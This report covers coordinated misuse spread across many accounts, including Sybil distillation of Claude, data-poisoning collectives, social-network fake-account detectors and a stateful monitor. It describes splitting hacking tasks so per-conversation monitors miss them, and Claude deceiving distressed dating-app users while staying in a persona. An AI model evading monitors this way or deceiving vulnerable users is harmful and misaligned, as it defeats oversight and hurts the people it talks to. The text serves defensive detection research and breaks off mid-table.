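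In *Crowding Out the Noise*, Solanki, Bhange and colleagues (2025) found that these side effects occur. They simulated collectives on four datasets: résumés, handwritten digits, photographs of everyday objects and bank marketing records. At each privacy budget they tried, from 15 down to 1, they looked for the smallest collective that succeeded almost every time. On all four datasets, stronger privacy required a larger collective. Their theory gives the same result and explains that size still helps because a larger group pulls the model harder towards its target, which makes the noise matter less.

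This protection makes the platform's model less accurate. Solanki and colleagues found that, on the photographs and the résumés, a firm couldn't use privacy to shut out collectives without making its model uncompetitive. The protection also works equally against a group with a fair complaint about how the platform treats it. Solanki and colleagues warn that a company could use privacy as a pretext for resisting such groups, though they found no specific evidence that any company had.

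### What a defender can do

Platforms should look for rare features that suddenly become common, because they will probably miss a collective if they watch only for a large share of unusual users. In the example of a million users, the 1% collective supplies 91% of all records with the signal and makes it eleven times as common. The false cars in the Ingolstadt simulation stood out in the same way, but only on the target roads. When a collective also changes its labels, another sign is that nearly all the new records with the signal carry the same label.

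A platform doesn't know which feature to watch. Many features of a résumé could serve as a signal, and some will become popular for innocent reasons, such as a new template in a word processor. As with the street-camera alerts, a sudden rise in one feature is a reason to inspect the records before deleting any. The platform can also repeat the researchers' test by adding the suspicious feature to ordinary records and checking whether the model's predictions change. If they do, the feature has gained influence over the model, regardless of who caused it.

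Preventing users from setting the labels seems to be the strongest defence in these experiments. On the résumés, it raised the share of data that a collective needed from under 0.5% to between 1% and 5%, and kept the group from reliably controlling the top prediction. In the car simulation, groups that wanted a Poor or Average rating could still have much effect only if they made up most of the platform. But not every platform can use this defence. One that handles résumés can pay its own staff to check the skills listed, while a music service has to rely on its listeners for data about their taste.

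A platform shouldn't count on users being too disorganised to attack it either. In the bound, α is a share of the data, so the formula is the same whether the records come from a thousand people or from one person with a thousand Sybil accounts. A single operator has nobody to recruit, no free riders and no members who misread the instructions. But the accounts need believable records and must pass any checks on new users, so the difficulty of setting them up may limit such an attack more than the share of data it needs.

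## How do many accounts misuse one AI service?

A company that wants to copy a rival's AI model can ask it a very large number of ordinary questions and keep the answers. If the company spreads the questions over thousands of Sybil accounts, they appear to come from thousands of customers. Anthropic, the US company that makes the AI model Claude, reported most of the documented cases. Much of the evidence therefore depends on one company's interpretation of its own logs.

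### Why a distillation prompt looks ordinary

*Distillation* means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In its basic form, the developer collects N prompts xᵢ with the teacher's answers yᵢ, then adjusts the student's parameters θ to make this quantity as small as possible:

L(θ) = −(1/N) × Σ log p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Here p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that the student gives the teacher's answer to the same prompt. Each exchange contributes 1/N of the total, so with 16 million exchanges, deleting one would barely change the student. The training happens on the developer's own computers, after the answers have left the service.

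The prompts can look like any customer's. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives an example modelled on prompts the company saw in bulk. In it, the user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and to back its insights with "complete and transparent reasoning", which a real analyst could reasonably request. In other prompts, users asked Claude to grade answers against a rubric. A teacher might do that with essays, but an AI developer can use the grades as rewards when training a model.

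According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), the Chinese developers Moonshot AI and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own users' requests to Claude. They passed off Claude's answers as their own models' and saved exchanges for training. The users didn't know Claude was involved, so their wording could not have revealed the developers' purpose.

Some of the requests were attempts to make Claude write out reasoning that Anthropic keeps hidden, which a per-request check can look for. But even a complete collection of harmless exchanges may not show what the student model will be able to do. Anthropic reports that, in its own research, distilled models gained dangerous biological or hacking capabilities from exchanges that contained little about either subject. It gives no measurements to support this claim. If the claim is true, a search for dangerous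 topics would miss the danger even if it covered every exchange.

### From 16 million exchanges to 151 million

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese developer, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and the developers went through resellers. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

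Anthropic made a larger accusation in June. Freifeld (2026), in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, describes a letter in which Anthropic attributed more than 28.8 million exchanges to a campaign by Alibaba, the Chinese technology and e-commerce company. The exchanges came from almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. In a September report, Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba for May to July, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. The two counts overlap, so they can't be added together. The report also attributed over 23 million exchanges to Moonshot in the same three months, and over 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July.

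Other US companies have described similar activity. According to congressional testimony by Mahmood (2026), OpenAI told a House committee in February that Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, were using "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" to copy American models. Google reported the same month that it had disrupted attempts to copy the reasoning of its Gemini models, including one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts. That is a small fraction of the volumes Anthropic reports, but the companies may count differently.

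In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint cybersecurity advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accused six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and MiniMax, of extracting billions of tokens (the word fragments that AI models process) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024.

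### What a per-account limit would have seen

The February totals work out at about 670 exchanges per account. Anthropic gave no dates for them, so they don't yield a daily rate, but several later figures do:

| Traffic that Anthropic reported | Exchanges | Accounts | Days | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 45 | 26 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | 3 million | 3,500 | 1 | 857 |
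| Moonshot, forwarded user requests | 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | 6 |
| Xiaomi, March and April | 400,000 | 1,500 | 20 | 13 |

At Alibaba's peak, the average account sent a request every 101 seconds, day and night. No person types at that pace for 24 hours, but a coding agent can, because it sends many requests to finish one task. A limit of 500 requests a day would have stopped those accounts, but it would also have interrupted some heavy users. It would not have affected accounts sending requests at the average rates in the other three rows, which are well within what one office worker might send.

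The daily averages understate how busy accounts were while open, because they are calculated as if every account was open for the whole period. In fact, Anthropic was closing accounts and new ones were replacing them. If each of the 25,000 accounts in the first row had lasted only five days, it would have sent about 230 requests a day. Some accounts must also have been much busier than others. In the February figures, Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges came through "hundreds" of accounts, an average of more than 3,400 each.

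As with votes on Arena's leaderboard, a lower daily limit per account makes an attacker open more accounts. The reseller network with 20,000 accounts could have handled the requests from Alibaba's busiest day at 150 per account. At a limit of 50, the same volume would have needed 60,000 accounts. The extra accounts would cost the attacker more, but the limit would also restrict every customer who sends more than 50 requests a day.

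### What linked the accounts

Spreading requests over many accounts keeps each account's total low, but the accounts must then work together, which leaves signs of coordination. Anthropic found that DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronised traffic in identical patterns and shared payment methods. It interpreted this as an attempt to balance the load between accounts, partly to avoid detection. Across all three February campaigns, the prompts were repetitive and concentrated on the few skills most useful for training a model, such as coding and using software tools.

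Moonshot used several types of account, which made its campaign harder to recognise as a single operation. Anthropic says it identified the company by matching request metadata to the public profiles of senior staff. The timing of MiniMax's traffic matched its published product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of the traffic switched to it within 24 hours. Thousands of unrelated customers would be unlikely to switch together so quickly, even though ordinary customers also try new models.

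In Alibaba's case, Anthropic found the same instruction in request after request. After it banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second group. Some accounts in the second group also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so the accounts belonged to a reseller with several customers. Evidence that accounts share an operator can identify a reseller without showing who wanted the answers. Banning the whole group may be justified, since the accounts were fraudulent, but it also cuts off people who only wanted help with their work.

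A single account can also carry requests from many people. While investigating research on dangerous viruses, Anthropic found one account that was relaying messages for more than a dozen unrelated customers. A developer may not need its own accounts to collect a model's responses. According to Anthropic, the Chinese company SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Those conversations came from many real users with no shared plan, so even a stateful monitor, which remembers requests from other accounts, might find no coordination.

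The NSA, CISA and FBI advise AI companies to watch for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, subscriptions with unusually heavy use, and traffic on the scale of a large business. Most of these signs can be seen by looking at a single account. They would probably have been more useful for detecting Alibaba's busiest accounts than Moonshot's accounts, which averaged six requests a day. The agencies also recommend comparing activity across AI companies, since the developers spread their requests over several providers.

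### Replies from the accused, and the dispute over distillation

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not immediately respond to the February accusations, according to Babu in *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic*. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when Chen and Zhang (2026) reported on the June letter in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* for the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. They quoted Tian Feng, former dean of a SenseTime research institute, who called distillation a widely used technique and the accusations an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Their article appeared before Anthropic's report named SenseTime.

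In July, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to build its new model, Kimi K3. The most specific rebuttal came from Moonshot employee Randy Xian, who replied on X that Fable 5 had become public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that training a new model in 15 days would be a world record (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Anthropic announced Fable 5 on 9 June, however, about five weeks before K3's release. Either interval is a good argument against the claim that Moonshot built K3 from scratch on Fable 5's answers, but a weaker one against the claim that it used those answers in the last stages of training, which can be much shorter.

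An advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI repeats the claim about Fable 5, but Anthropic says the vast majority of the requests Moonshot forwarded went to Opus, a different line of Claude models. The advisory also mistakenly lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, although neither was released until after that period. DeepSeek may have used them later, but the error is a reason not to treat the agencies' list as precise.

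In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce dismissed the US accusations as baseless. The spokesperson said that many US companies had distilled Chinese models and called the American position a double standard. Critics outside China make a related complaint. Fortune (2026) discussed the February accusations alongside Anthropic's agreement to pay $1.5 billion to authors who alleged that it had downloaded their books from pirate libraries to train its models.

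Others object to treating distillation itself as misuse. Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told the US Senate that distillation is "not inherently nefarious". AI companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and academics use distillation in research on companies' models. Several experts in Shen's article argued that copying a model's outputs isn't theft of intellectual property, because nobody holds copyright in them. Caixin (2026) reported that Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and others signed a letter in July urging policymakers not to confuse legitimate model development with unauthorised data collection. A Chinese compliance specialist told Caixin that neither US nor Chinese law defines distillation clearly enough to support a lawsuit.

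Anthropic agrees that distillation is a legitimate method but objects to covert campaigns that use fraudulent accounts to copy a competitor's model. It argues that the copies lose the safeguards that stop Claude from helping with weapons or hacking. Someone who rejects Anthropic's views on intellectual property could still object to accounts opened with false identities and stolen cards, or to Moonshot sending customers' private data to another company without telling them.

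The accusations are harder to verify. Anthropic has described its evidence in some detail, but outsiders can't inspect the logs, and the company competes with the developers it accuses. The number and variety of signals make a large network of false accounts very plausible. The totals are weaker evidence of how much Claude improved any Chinese model, because 151 million exchanges measure only how much a company collected.

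### An espionage campaign divided into small tasks

An attacker can also divide an operation into steps that do harm only when combined in the right order, whereas order hardly matters in distillation. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The group succeeded in a few cases.

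The attackers' software split the work into small technical tasks that each looked innocent. Security staff regularly ask for network scans and password tests, which are legitimate when the network's owner has agreed to them, but it is usually impossible to tell from the request whether the owner has agreed. The tasks look much more suspicious together, when the same organisation's network is scanned, then tested with stolen passwords, and finally searched for valuable files.

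Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and spent about ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it identified them. One sign was speed. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, and at the busiest times it handled several requests a second, far faster than a human hacker could. But speed is becoming a less useful sign because legitimate security teams also use AI agents. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that attackers of every kind it had investigated, from state services to lone individuals, had since adopted the same way of working.

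### A dating service staffed by Claude

A conversation can show no sign of fraud because the lie is told outside it. In April 2026, Anthropic found that an app studio in China was using Claude to play people on more than 20 dating apps, which it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people. Once users had used up their allowance, they had to buy coins to keep chatting. The studio also hired real people for video calls and other tasks Claude couldn't do, with about one real person for every three personas.

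Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages in those two weeks, or around 36 a day for each persona and 94 in total for each person, which would be unremarkable on a dating app. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play or companion service. They told the personas never to reveal that they were automated, but a character in a role-play may also have to stay in character. The same conversations might have deceived nobody in an app that told its customers they were chatting with AI. They were fraudulent because of the advertising, which Claude didn't see during a chat.

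The harm was occasionally visible. In a small number of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, including some with users who disclosed serious illness or acute distress, Claude recognised the problem in its reasoning but stayed in character. A check on single conversations might have caught these cases, but it would have had much less evidence to work with in the rest.

Anthropic doesn't say what first drew its attention to the studio. Most of the accounts belonged to reseller networks of the kind used for distillation, and Anthropic's general checks for account abuse often catch these networks. The studio had set up many throwaway organisations as customers, and its traffic passed through a shared server in the United States. It had also used Claude to build the apps, and developer documents described features designed to hide parts of the apps from app-store reviewers. This material was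 probably more revealing than the chats because it connected thousands of apparently separate romances to one business.

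## How do platforms detect accounts that act together?

A platform can compare accounts with one another even when no single request gives it grounds for refusal. *Beyond Disinformation* (2026) notes that most such methods rely on the assumption that legitimate users behave in ways that are at least partly their own. Two strangers may like the same Facebook page, but they are unlikely to like the same ten pages on the same afternoons.

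Accounts run by one operator often share features that platforms can detect, because keeping the accounts separate costs money. Cao, Yang and colleagues point out in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (2014) that attackers have a limited number of machines, so many of their accounts connect from the same internet addresses. Customers who buy followers or likes also want a set number by a deadline, so the accounts act on the same target at about the same time. Payments can also link accounts, as they did for those that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek.

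### Accounts that act at the same time

Facebook used a system called CopyCatch to find fake likes. *CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) defines a suspicious group as at least n accounts that have all liked the same m pages, with the group's likes for each page falling within a set time window. The paper's example uses 20 accounts, five pages and a one-week window, but Facebook keeps its real limits secret. Each page has its own window, and the windows can be months apart, so the system can still detect a group that waits between pages.

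Checking every combination of accounts and pages would take far too long on a network with a billion users. CopyCatch instead searches from many random starting points:

1. It picks one like at random and notes the page and the time.
2. It finds other accounts that liked the page at about that time.
3. It looks for more pages that many of these accounts liked close together.
4. It keeps the accounts that fit most of the pages, adds any others that fit, and adjusts the time windows.
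5. It repeats the last two steps until the group stops changing, or for a fixed number of rounds.

The rule restricts a group far more than a platform could restrict one person. Suppose an attacker has 1,000 accounts and wants to promote 100 pages. Without the rule, the accounts could produce 100,000 likes. With the example limits, all 1,000 accounts can like the first four pages, because a group must share five to be suspicious. From the fifth page on, only 19 accounts can like each page in the same week. If the attacker fills the pages one after another, the immediate total is:

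4 × 1,000 + 96 × 19 = 5,824

An attacker could do better by distributing the accounts more carefully. Beutel and colleagues think it helps the defender that finding the best distribution is an old unsolved problem in graph theory, but an attacker only needs a distribution that works better than filling the pages in order.

In February 2013, the researchers investigated 22 randomly chosen groups that CopyCatch had caught and found that all of them involved deceit. Fake accounts were behind only five, malicious browser extensions were behind 13, and other malware, stolen passwords or trickery were behind the remaining four. Many of the coordinated accounts therefore belonged to real people who probably didn't know they were taking part. Facebook removed some of the accounts' likes from the past month and stopped them from liking pages for the next month, a fairly mild penalty that suits such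 cases.

CopyCatch was designed for actions that a user can take only once per target. SynchroTrap, which Facebook later used on both Facebook and Instagram, also handles repeated actions such as logins and photo uploads. It counts two actions as a match if they involve the same object, such as an internet address or a page, and happen within a set time of each other, such as an hour. It then scores each pair of accounts:

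similarity = matched actions / (A's actions + B's actions − matched actions)

Suppose account A uploads ten photos in a week, account B uploads eight from the same address, and six of the uploads match. Their similarity is 6 / (10 + 8 − 6) = 0.5. Two housemates who upload the same numbers of photos but have only one match score 1/17, or about 0.06.

SynchroTrap links every pair above a threshold and treats each connected set of accounts as a group. If A resembles B and B resembles C, all three end up together, even if A and C have little in common. Such chains could draw in an honest account, so Facebook discarded groups of fewer than 200 accounts. The results for August 2013 were:

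| Activity | Campaigns | Accounts | Sampled accounts confirmed malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page likes | 201 | 730,000 | 99.0% |
| Instagram follows | 531 | 589,000 | 99.7% |
| Logins | 321 | 564,000 | 100% |
| App installations | 74 | 164,000 | 100% |
| Photo uploads | 29 | 120,000 | 100% |

Facebook's existing detectors for likes, follows and logins had missed about 87% of the accounts that SynchroTrap found there. The last column shows that SynchroTrap rarely flagged innocent accounts. It doesn't show *recall*, the share of real attacks that a monitor catches, because nobody knew how many malicious accounts remained.

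To avoid SynchroTrap, an attacker has to spread actions over more time, more addresses or more targets, which raises costs and makes deadlines harder to meet. Cao and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how many accounts can act on one target undetected, but with hour-long windows over a week, that limit is about 10⁴⁹, so in practice only the cost restrains the attacker.

Honest users are most likely to be flagged by mistake when they share an internet address or react to the same events. Facebook saw a few addresses with more than 100,000 daily users each. Requiring repeated matches protects people whose actions happen to match once, but it also misses groups that coordinate only once. Walz's fifty Waymo customers acted together on only one evening, so they would have shown no repeated matches. The drivers at Reagan National switched off their apps together several times a night and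 would have matched closely, but their group of 120 to 150 is below Facebook's threshold of 200.

The time window a detector uses determines whether similar behaviour counts as coordination or coincidence (*Setting the clock*, 2026). In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) studied 195 public Telegram channels and found that half of all forwarded posts were forwarded within about two hours of the original, and a tenth within about two minutes. A detector with a two-hour window would therefore match a lot of ordinary news sharing.

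### Accounts that concentrate on the same targets

An attacker who spreads false reviews over a year can escape a test of timing, but the reviews still connect the accounts to the products they were hired to promote. Hooi, Song and colleagues (2016), in *FRAUDAR*, look for sets of accounts and products with unusually many links between them, where a link can be a review or a follow. In its simplest form, the score is:

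density = links within the set / (accounts + products in the set)

If 20 accounts all review the same 10 products, their reviews form 200 links among 30 nodes (the accounts and products), a density of 6.7 links per node. A site with 10,000 accounts, 1,000 products and 30,000 reviews has a density of 30,000 / 11,000, or about 2.7.

FRAUDAR finds dense sets by starting with the whole site and repeatedly removing the account or product with the fewest links to the rest. It recalculates the density after each removal and, when nothing is left, returns the set that had the highest density. Each of the 20 accounts has ten links within its group and each product has 20, so people who wrote one or two reviews are removed long before these accounts and products.

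This shortcut may miss the densest set, but Hooi and colleagues prove that it always returns one at least half as dense. Suppose the densest honest set on the site scores 3. Because the 20 accounts and their products score 6.7, FRAUDAR must return a set that scores at least 3.3. No honest set scores that high, so the returned set must include some of the false reviews. FRAUDAR might still find a paid group that scores less than 6, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

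Fake accounts often review popular products as camouflage. If each of the 20 accounts also reviewed 50 bestsellers, paid reviews would fall from 100% to 17% of each account's total, which could fool a check that looks at accounts one at a time. The density of the original set would still be 6.7, because the new reviews all link to products outside it.

Bestsellers attract many honest reviews, so FRAUDAR gives each of those reviews less weight. A review of a product with d reviews has a weight of 1/log(d + 5), so a review of a product with 20 reviews counts about 2.6 times as much as a review of one with 5,000. The weight has to depend on the product, not the reviewer, because if reviews from busy accounts counted for less, false accounts could look less suspicious by posting more.

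The FRAUDAR algorithm was tested on 2009 Twitter data covering 41.7 million users and 1.47 billion follows. It picked out a group of 4,031 followers and 4,313 accounts they followed, with nearly 12 million follows between them, or 68% of all those possible. The researchers checked 125 accounts from each side by hand, without knowing which accounts the algorithm had flagged. They labelled 57% of the followers and 40% of the followed accounts as fraudulent, deleted or suspended, compared with 12% of randomly chosen users and 25% of users with similar numbers of followers. This is strong evidence that the group as a whole was suspicious, but not enough to justify banning every account in it.

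An attacker can lower the density by using more accounts. If 200 accounts each reviewed one product, the ten products would still get 20 false reviews each, but the density would be 200 / 210, or less than 1. The attacker would have to create and maintain 180 extra accounts. Using TripAdvisor data, Hooi and colleagues calculated that 50 false accounts promoting 100 products could post only about two reviews each before they were certain to be detected.

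An operator can't distinguish a paid group from an enthusiastic one by density alone. Twenty regulars who review all ten restaurants in a small town form the same pattern as the 20 accounts in the example. The operator would need other evidence, such as suspicious wording, before punishing anyone, and FRAUDAR allows operators to add such evidence to the score.

### Accounts that few real people know

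SybilRank, the algorithm that Wang and colleagues later applied to records of which phones had met, originally ranked the users of a social network. False accounts there can befriend each other without limit, but each friendship with a real person needs that person's consent. Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues, in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*, describe how it works:

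1. Staff check a few accounts by hand, and the algorithm divides a fixed amount of trust among those that are real.
2. In each round, every account splits its trust equally among its friends and receives a share from each of them.
3. The algorithm stops after a small number of rounds, which grows with the logarithm of the number of users.
4. It divides each account's trust by its number of friends and ranks the accounts by the result.

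The process has to stop after the first few rounds, when little trust has crossed the few friendships between real and false accounts. If the rounds continued indefinitely, every account would end up with the same trust per friend.

Take four real users, A, B, C and D, who are all friends with each other, and three false accounts, X, Y and Z, who are also all friends. Staff have verified A, who starts with 1,080 units of trust. After three rounds, the trust per friend is:

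| Account | Only D has befriended a false account (X) | B, C and D have each befriended one |
|---|---|---|
| A | 66.7 | 45 |
| B and C | 80 | 52.5 |
| D | 70 | 52.5 |
| X | 20 | 35 |
| Y and Z | 15 | 35 |

With one false friendship, the lowest real user has more than three times the score of the highest false account. With three, the lowest real user scores 45 and the highest false account scores 35. The false accounts gained trust without changing their own activity, because more real people accepted their requests.

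Tuenti, then Spain's largest social network, tried SybilRank on its 11 million users in 2011. Staff inspected samples from the bottom of the ranking and found that nearly all of the lowest 50,000 accounts were fake, as were about 90% of the lowest 200,000. Higher in the ranking, the share dropped abruptly to about 50% and later to about 10%, as fake accounts with real friends began to appear. Only about 5% of the accounts that users reported were fake. The researchers estimated that finding 180,000 fakes would take about 570 hours of checking with SybilRank and 10,300 hours with user reports.

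New users are the most likely to be mistaken for fake accounts because they haven't had time to make friends, so Tuenti left very recent accounts out of the ranking. People in small, isolated communities can also look fake if no verified user is nearby in the network, so the researchers spread the starting trust over 595 communities that an algorithm had found.

Boshmaf, Logothetis and colleagues (2015) report in *Íntegro* that attackers could buy connections to 1,000 real users for $26 or less. Their detection system first predicts which real users are likely to accept a stranger's request, based on details such as their number of friends, and then lets less trust flow through those users' friendships. It uses real users' details because attackers can disguise their own accounts but have no control over the people they befriend.

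Of the 20,000 Tuenti accounts that Íntegro ranked lowest, 95% were fake, compared with 43% for SybilRank. SybilRank had done far better in the 2011 trial, perhaps because Tuenti had not yet removed the poorly connected fakes. Íntegro probably disadvantages some honest users, since it gives less trust to someone whose friends all accept friend requests from strangers. *Friend or Faux* (2020) describes a later Facebook method for detecting new fake accounts by how people respond to their friend requests. It had more than a 90% chance of ranking a random fake account as more suspicious than a random real one, even when the accounts had sent only a few requests.

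Hijacked accounts are harder to detect with any test based on friendships, because their friends are real. When the SynchroTrap team ran SybilRank on the accounts it had caught by timing, most of those that had installed malicious apps ranked in the bottom quarter of Facebook users, but some accounts ranked in the middle or near the top, so their friendships would not have exposed them.

### When AI makes every post different

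Many campaigns still make no effort to hide. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026) identified 734,173 coordinated accounts on Japanese-language X. X had already suspended 96.8% of them when the researchers checked. The accounts were mostly commercial, and only 0.038% of their posts contained political claims. Most of the reactions they received came from their own network. The high suspension rate suggests that the researchers had found real abuse, but it provides little information about quieter campaigns that neither they nor X noticed.

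Researchers usually find coordinated networks by connecting accounts that share unusual material. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026), for example, compared hashtags, links, wording, retweeted accounts and images, and ignored items that fewer than five accounts had used. A campaign whose posts are all written by AI can avoid most of these matches, because AI can reword or translate the same message for each post.

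Antonakaki and Ioannidis tested how well detectors find coordinated AI-written campaigns on Telegram. They collected 1.07 million messages from March to August 2025, mostly from channels that cover war and geopolitics, and added the campaigns to this data, so they knew which channels a detector should find. Detectors that looked for identical text, shared links or synchronised posting failed once a campaign reworded its messages, staggered them or left out links. A detector that compared the meaning of messages across languages found the loud campaigns, even when their posts were translations of each other, but missed the quiet ones.

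Comparing messages by meaning also makes honest agreement look like coordination. On 13 June 2025, the first day of a war between Iran and Israel, the channels posted 10,201 messages about the region's conflicts, ten times the median for that summer. Many of those messages must have been similar because they reported the same events. Antonakaki and Ioannidis found that false alarms fell unevenly on different political perspectives, so a platform that acted on them automatically could silence one side more than the other. Their data covered only English and Russian, and Israeli channels supplied just 5% of the messages about the conflict, so the pattern might differ in a broader sample.

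They also built a simulated Telegram in which AI models wrote the channels' posts. All the detectors failed there, because the simulated channels' ordinary posts were about 40 times more similar to one another in meaning than real posts are. Planted campaigns are a useful test, but the ordinary posts around them have to come from real people.

A group's links and timing may still reveal it when its wording doesn't. *TH-GNN* (2026) argues that paraphrasing the AI-written profiles that attackers add to recommender systems removes the statistical traces AI-text detectors rely on, but leaves the pattern of who rated what. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes FraudSquad, which combines evidence from wording with evidence from links and timing. It represents the meaning of each review numerically, places the review in a network of reviews, and learns which combinations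 of similar language and synchronised posting are abnormal.

High accuracy in such studies can be misleading. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) warns that tests often compare bots with randomly chosen users, which inflates the results because a detector can succeed just by flagging accounts that post a lot. The survey recommends comparing bots with very active honest users instead, and testing on later events than those in the detector's training data.

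### Starting from the damage

Guo, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse*, reverse the usual order. Their method first measures whether a product's ratings have been distorted, without looking at who posted them, and then identifies the accounts that repeatedly appear where distortion occurs.

For each batch of ratings, it calculates how far the distribution has moved from the product's normal one. The distance is the average number of stars by which the ratings would have to change to restore the normal pattern. Even honest batches never match the norm exactly, so the method subtracts the distance to expect from chance:

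evidence = observed distance − distance expected by chance

Each account's score is the sum of the evidence from every batch it contributed to. An account that rated products in three batches with evidence of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6 scores 1.5. An equally active account in ordinary batches collects small positive and negative amounts that tend to cancel out.

Comparing the distributions of ratings can reveal attacks that leave the average unchanged. If an attack replaces two three-star ratings in a batch of ten with a one and a five, the mean stays the same, but the ratings have shifted by an average of 0.4 stars. In tests of this kind of attack, the method had a 91% chance of ranking a random attacking account as more suspicious than a matched innocent one, or 97% with a different measure of distance. Methods based on the mean or on how often an account posted did no better than chance.

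Those tests used real Amazon review histories with simulated attackers. In a more general test against innocent accounts with identical activity, the figure was 74%. That is useful for deciding which accounts to investigate but far too low for automatic bans. Evidence of repeated joint activity helped. In a test that mixed different kinds of coordination, the better of the two methods reached 75% alone, and a simple combination of the two reached 87%.

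The method depends on attackers reusing accounts. When Guo and colleagues spread the same false ratings over so many accounts that there was little reuse, the figure fell to 50%, the same as guessing. The platform could still detect that the ratings were distorted and freeze the page or discount the batch, as Yelp and Steam do, but it couldn't identify the accounts responsible.

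## Can a monitor catch misuse spread across many AI accounts?

Monitors can catch some misuse spread across many accounts. In a test with simulated traffic, a monitor that compared accounts caught about two-thirds of the hacking campaigns, while one that read each conversation separately caught 55%. Both refused the same small share of harmless conversations.

The methods social networks use to catch coordinated accounts don't carry over easily to AI misuse. CopyCatch and SynchroTrap look for accounts that act on the same target at about the same time, but accounts that split up a harmful task make different requests, and only the attacker sees the answers together. An AI company therefore has to find the connection in the requests themselves. Some monitors check one conversation at a time, and others track one user across sessions. Both can miss a task spread over several accounts, so catching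 it takes a monitor that compares requests from different accounts.

### Comparing accounts as requests arrive

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* describes a stateful monitor that works in real time, so it can refuse a request before an AI agent acts on it. For each request:

1. A language model reads the current conversation and scores how suspicious it looks, from 0 to 1. This is the standard monitor, which knows nothing about other accounts.
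2. Another model turns the conversation into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together.
3. The system compares the embedding with the centre of each existing *cluster*, a group of similar conversations from any account. If the nearest centre is close enough, the conversation joins that cluster and the centre shifts slightly. Otherwise, the conversation starts a new cluster.
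4. Each cluster keeps a list of its most suspicious entries, without duplicates.
5. A second judging model steps in only if the request itself looks quite suspicious, or if the cluster has collected enough suspicious entries from several sessions. It reads the request alongside those entries and decides whether to allow it.

Suppose the standard monitor refuses any request that scores above 0.9, and a cluster of requests goes to the second judge when its three highest scores are each at least 0.4 and add up to more than 1.5. If three accounts send requests in the same cluster that score 0.5, 0.55 and 0.6, the standard monitor would allow each one, but the scores add up to 1.65, so the cluster goes to the second judge. (These thresholds are invented; the researchers tuned theirs on separate data.) The second judge's instructions are to give more weight to evidence from different sessions than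 to repetition within one, and not to refuse a request just because it mentions a security flaw.

The clusters keep the cost down. One of the paper's tests used 27,200 harmless conversations, which form about 370 million pairs. If they fell into 500 clusters, the system would need only 500 comparisons to place a new request. With N earlier conversations, M clusters and d numbers in each embedding, the work grows as follows:

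| Method | Work for each new request |
|---|---|
| Regroup all earlier conversations | d × N² |
| Compare with every earlier conversation | d × N |
| Compare with the centre of each cluster | d × M + M log M |

The last term is the work of sorting the clusters by closeness. The method saves compute only if there are far fewer clusters than conversations. Having a language model read several conversations takes much more compute than any of these comparisons, so the second judge reviews only a small fraction of requests.

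### How much the comparison added

For the test, the researchers used hard tasks from hacking competitions. They had a weaker AI model split each task across several conversations with GPT-5.2, none of which contained the whole goal. The weaker model solved none of the tasks alone but solved 37–40% of them this way, so an attacker would get real help from GPT-5.2 without showing it the full task. In a preliminary comparison, the standard monitor caught nearly every attack that stayed within one conversation, but only about 20% of those spread across accounts.

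In the main experiment, the researchers hid the attacks among harmless conversations with coding agents and chatbots. They ran 50 attack tasks five times, with new harmless conversations each time. Both monitors used the same judging model, GPT-4.1 mini, so any difference in their results should come from the comparison between accounts. An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests.

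| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught (recall) | Harmless conversations refused (false positive rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
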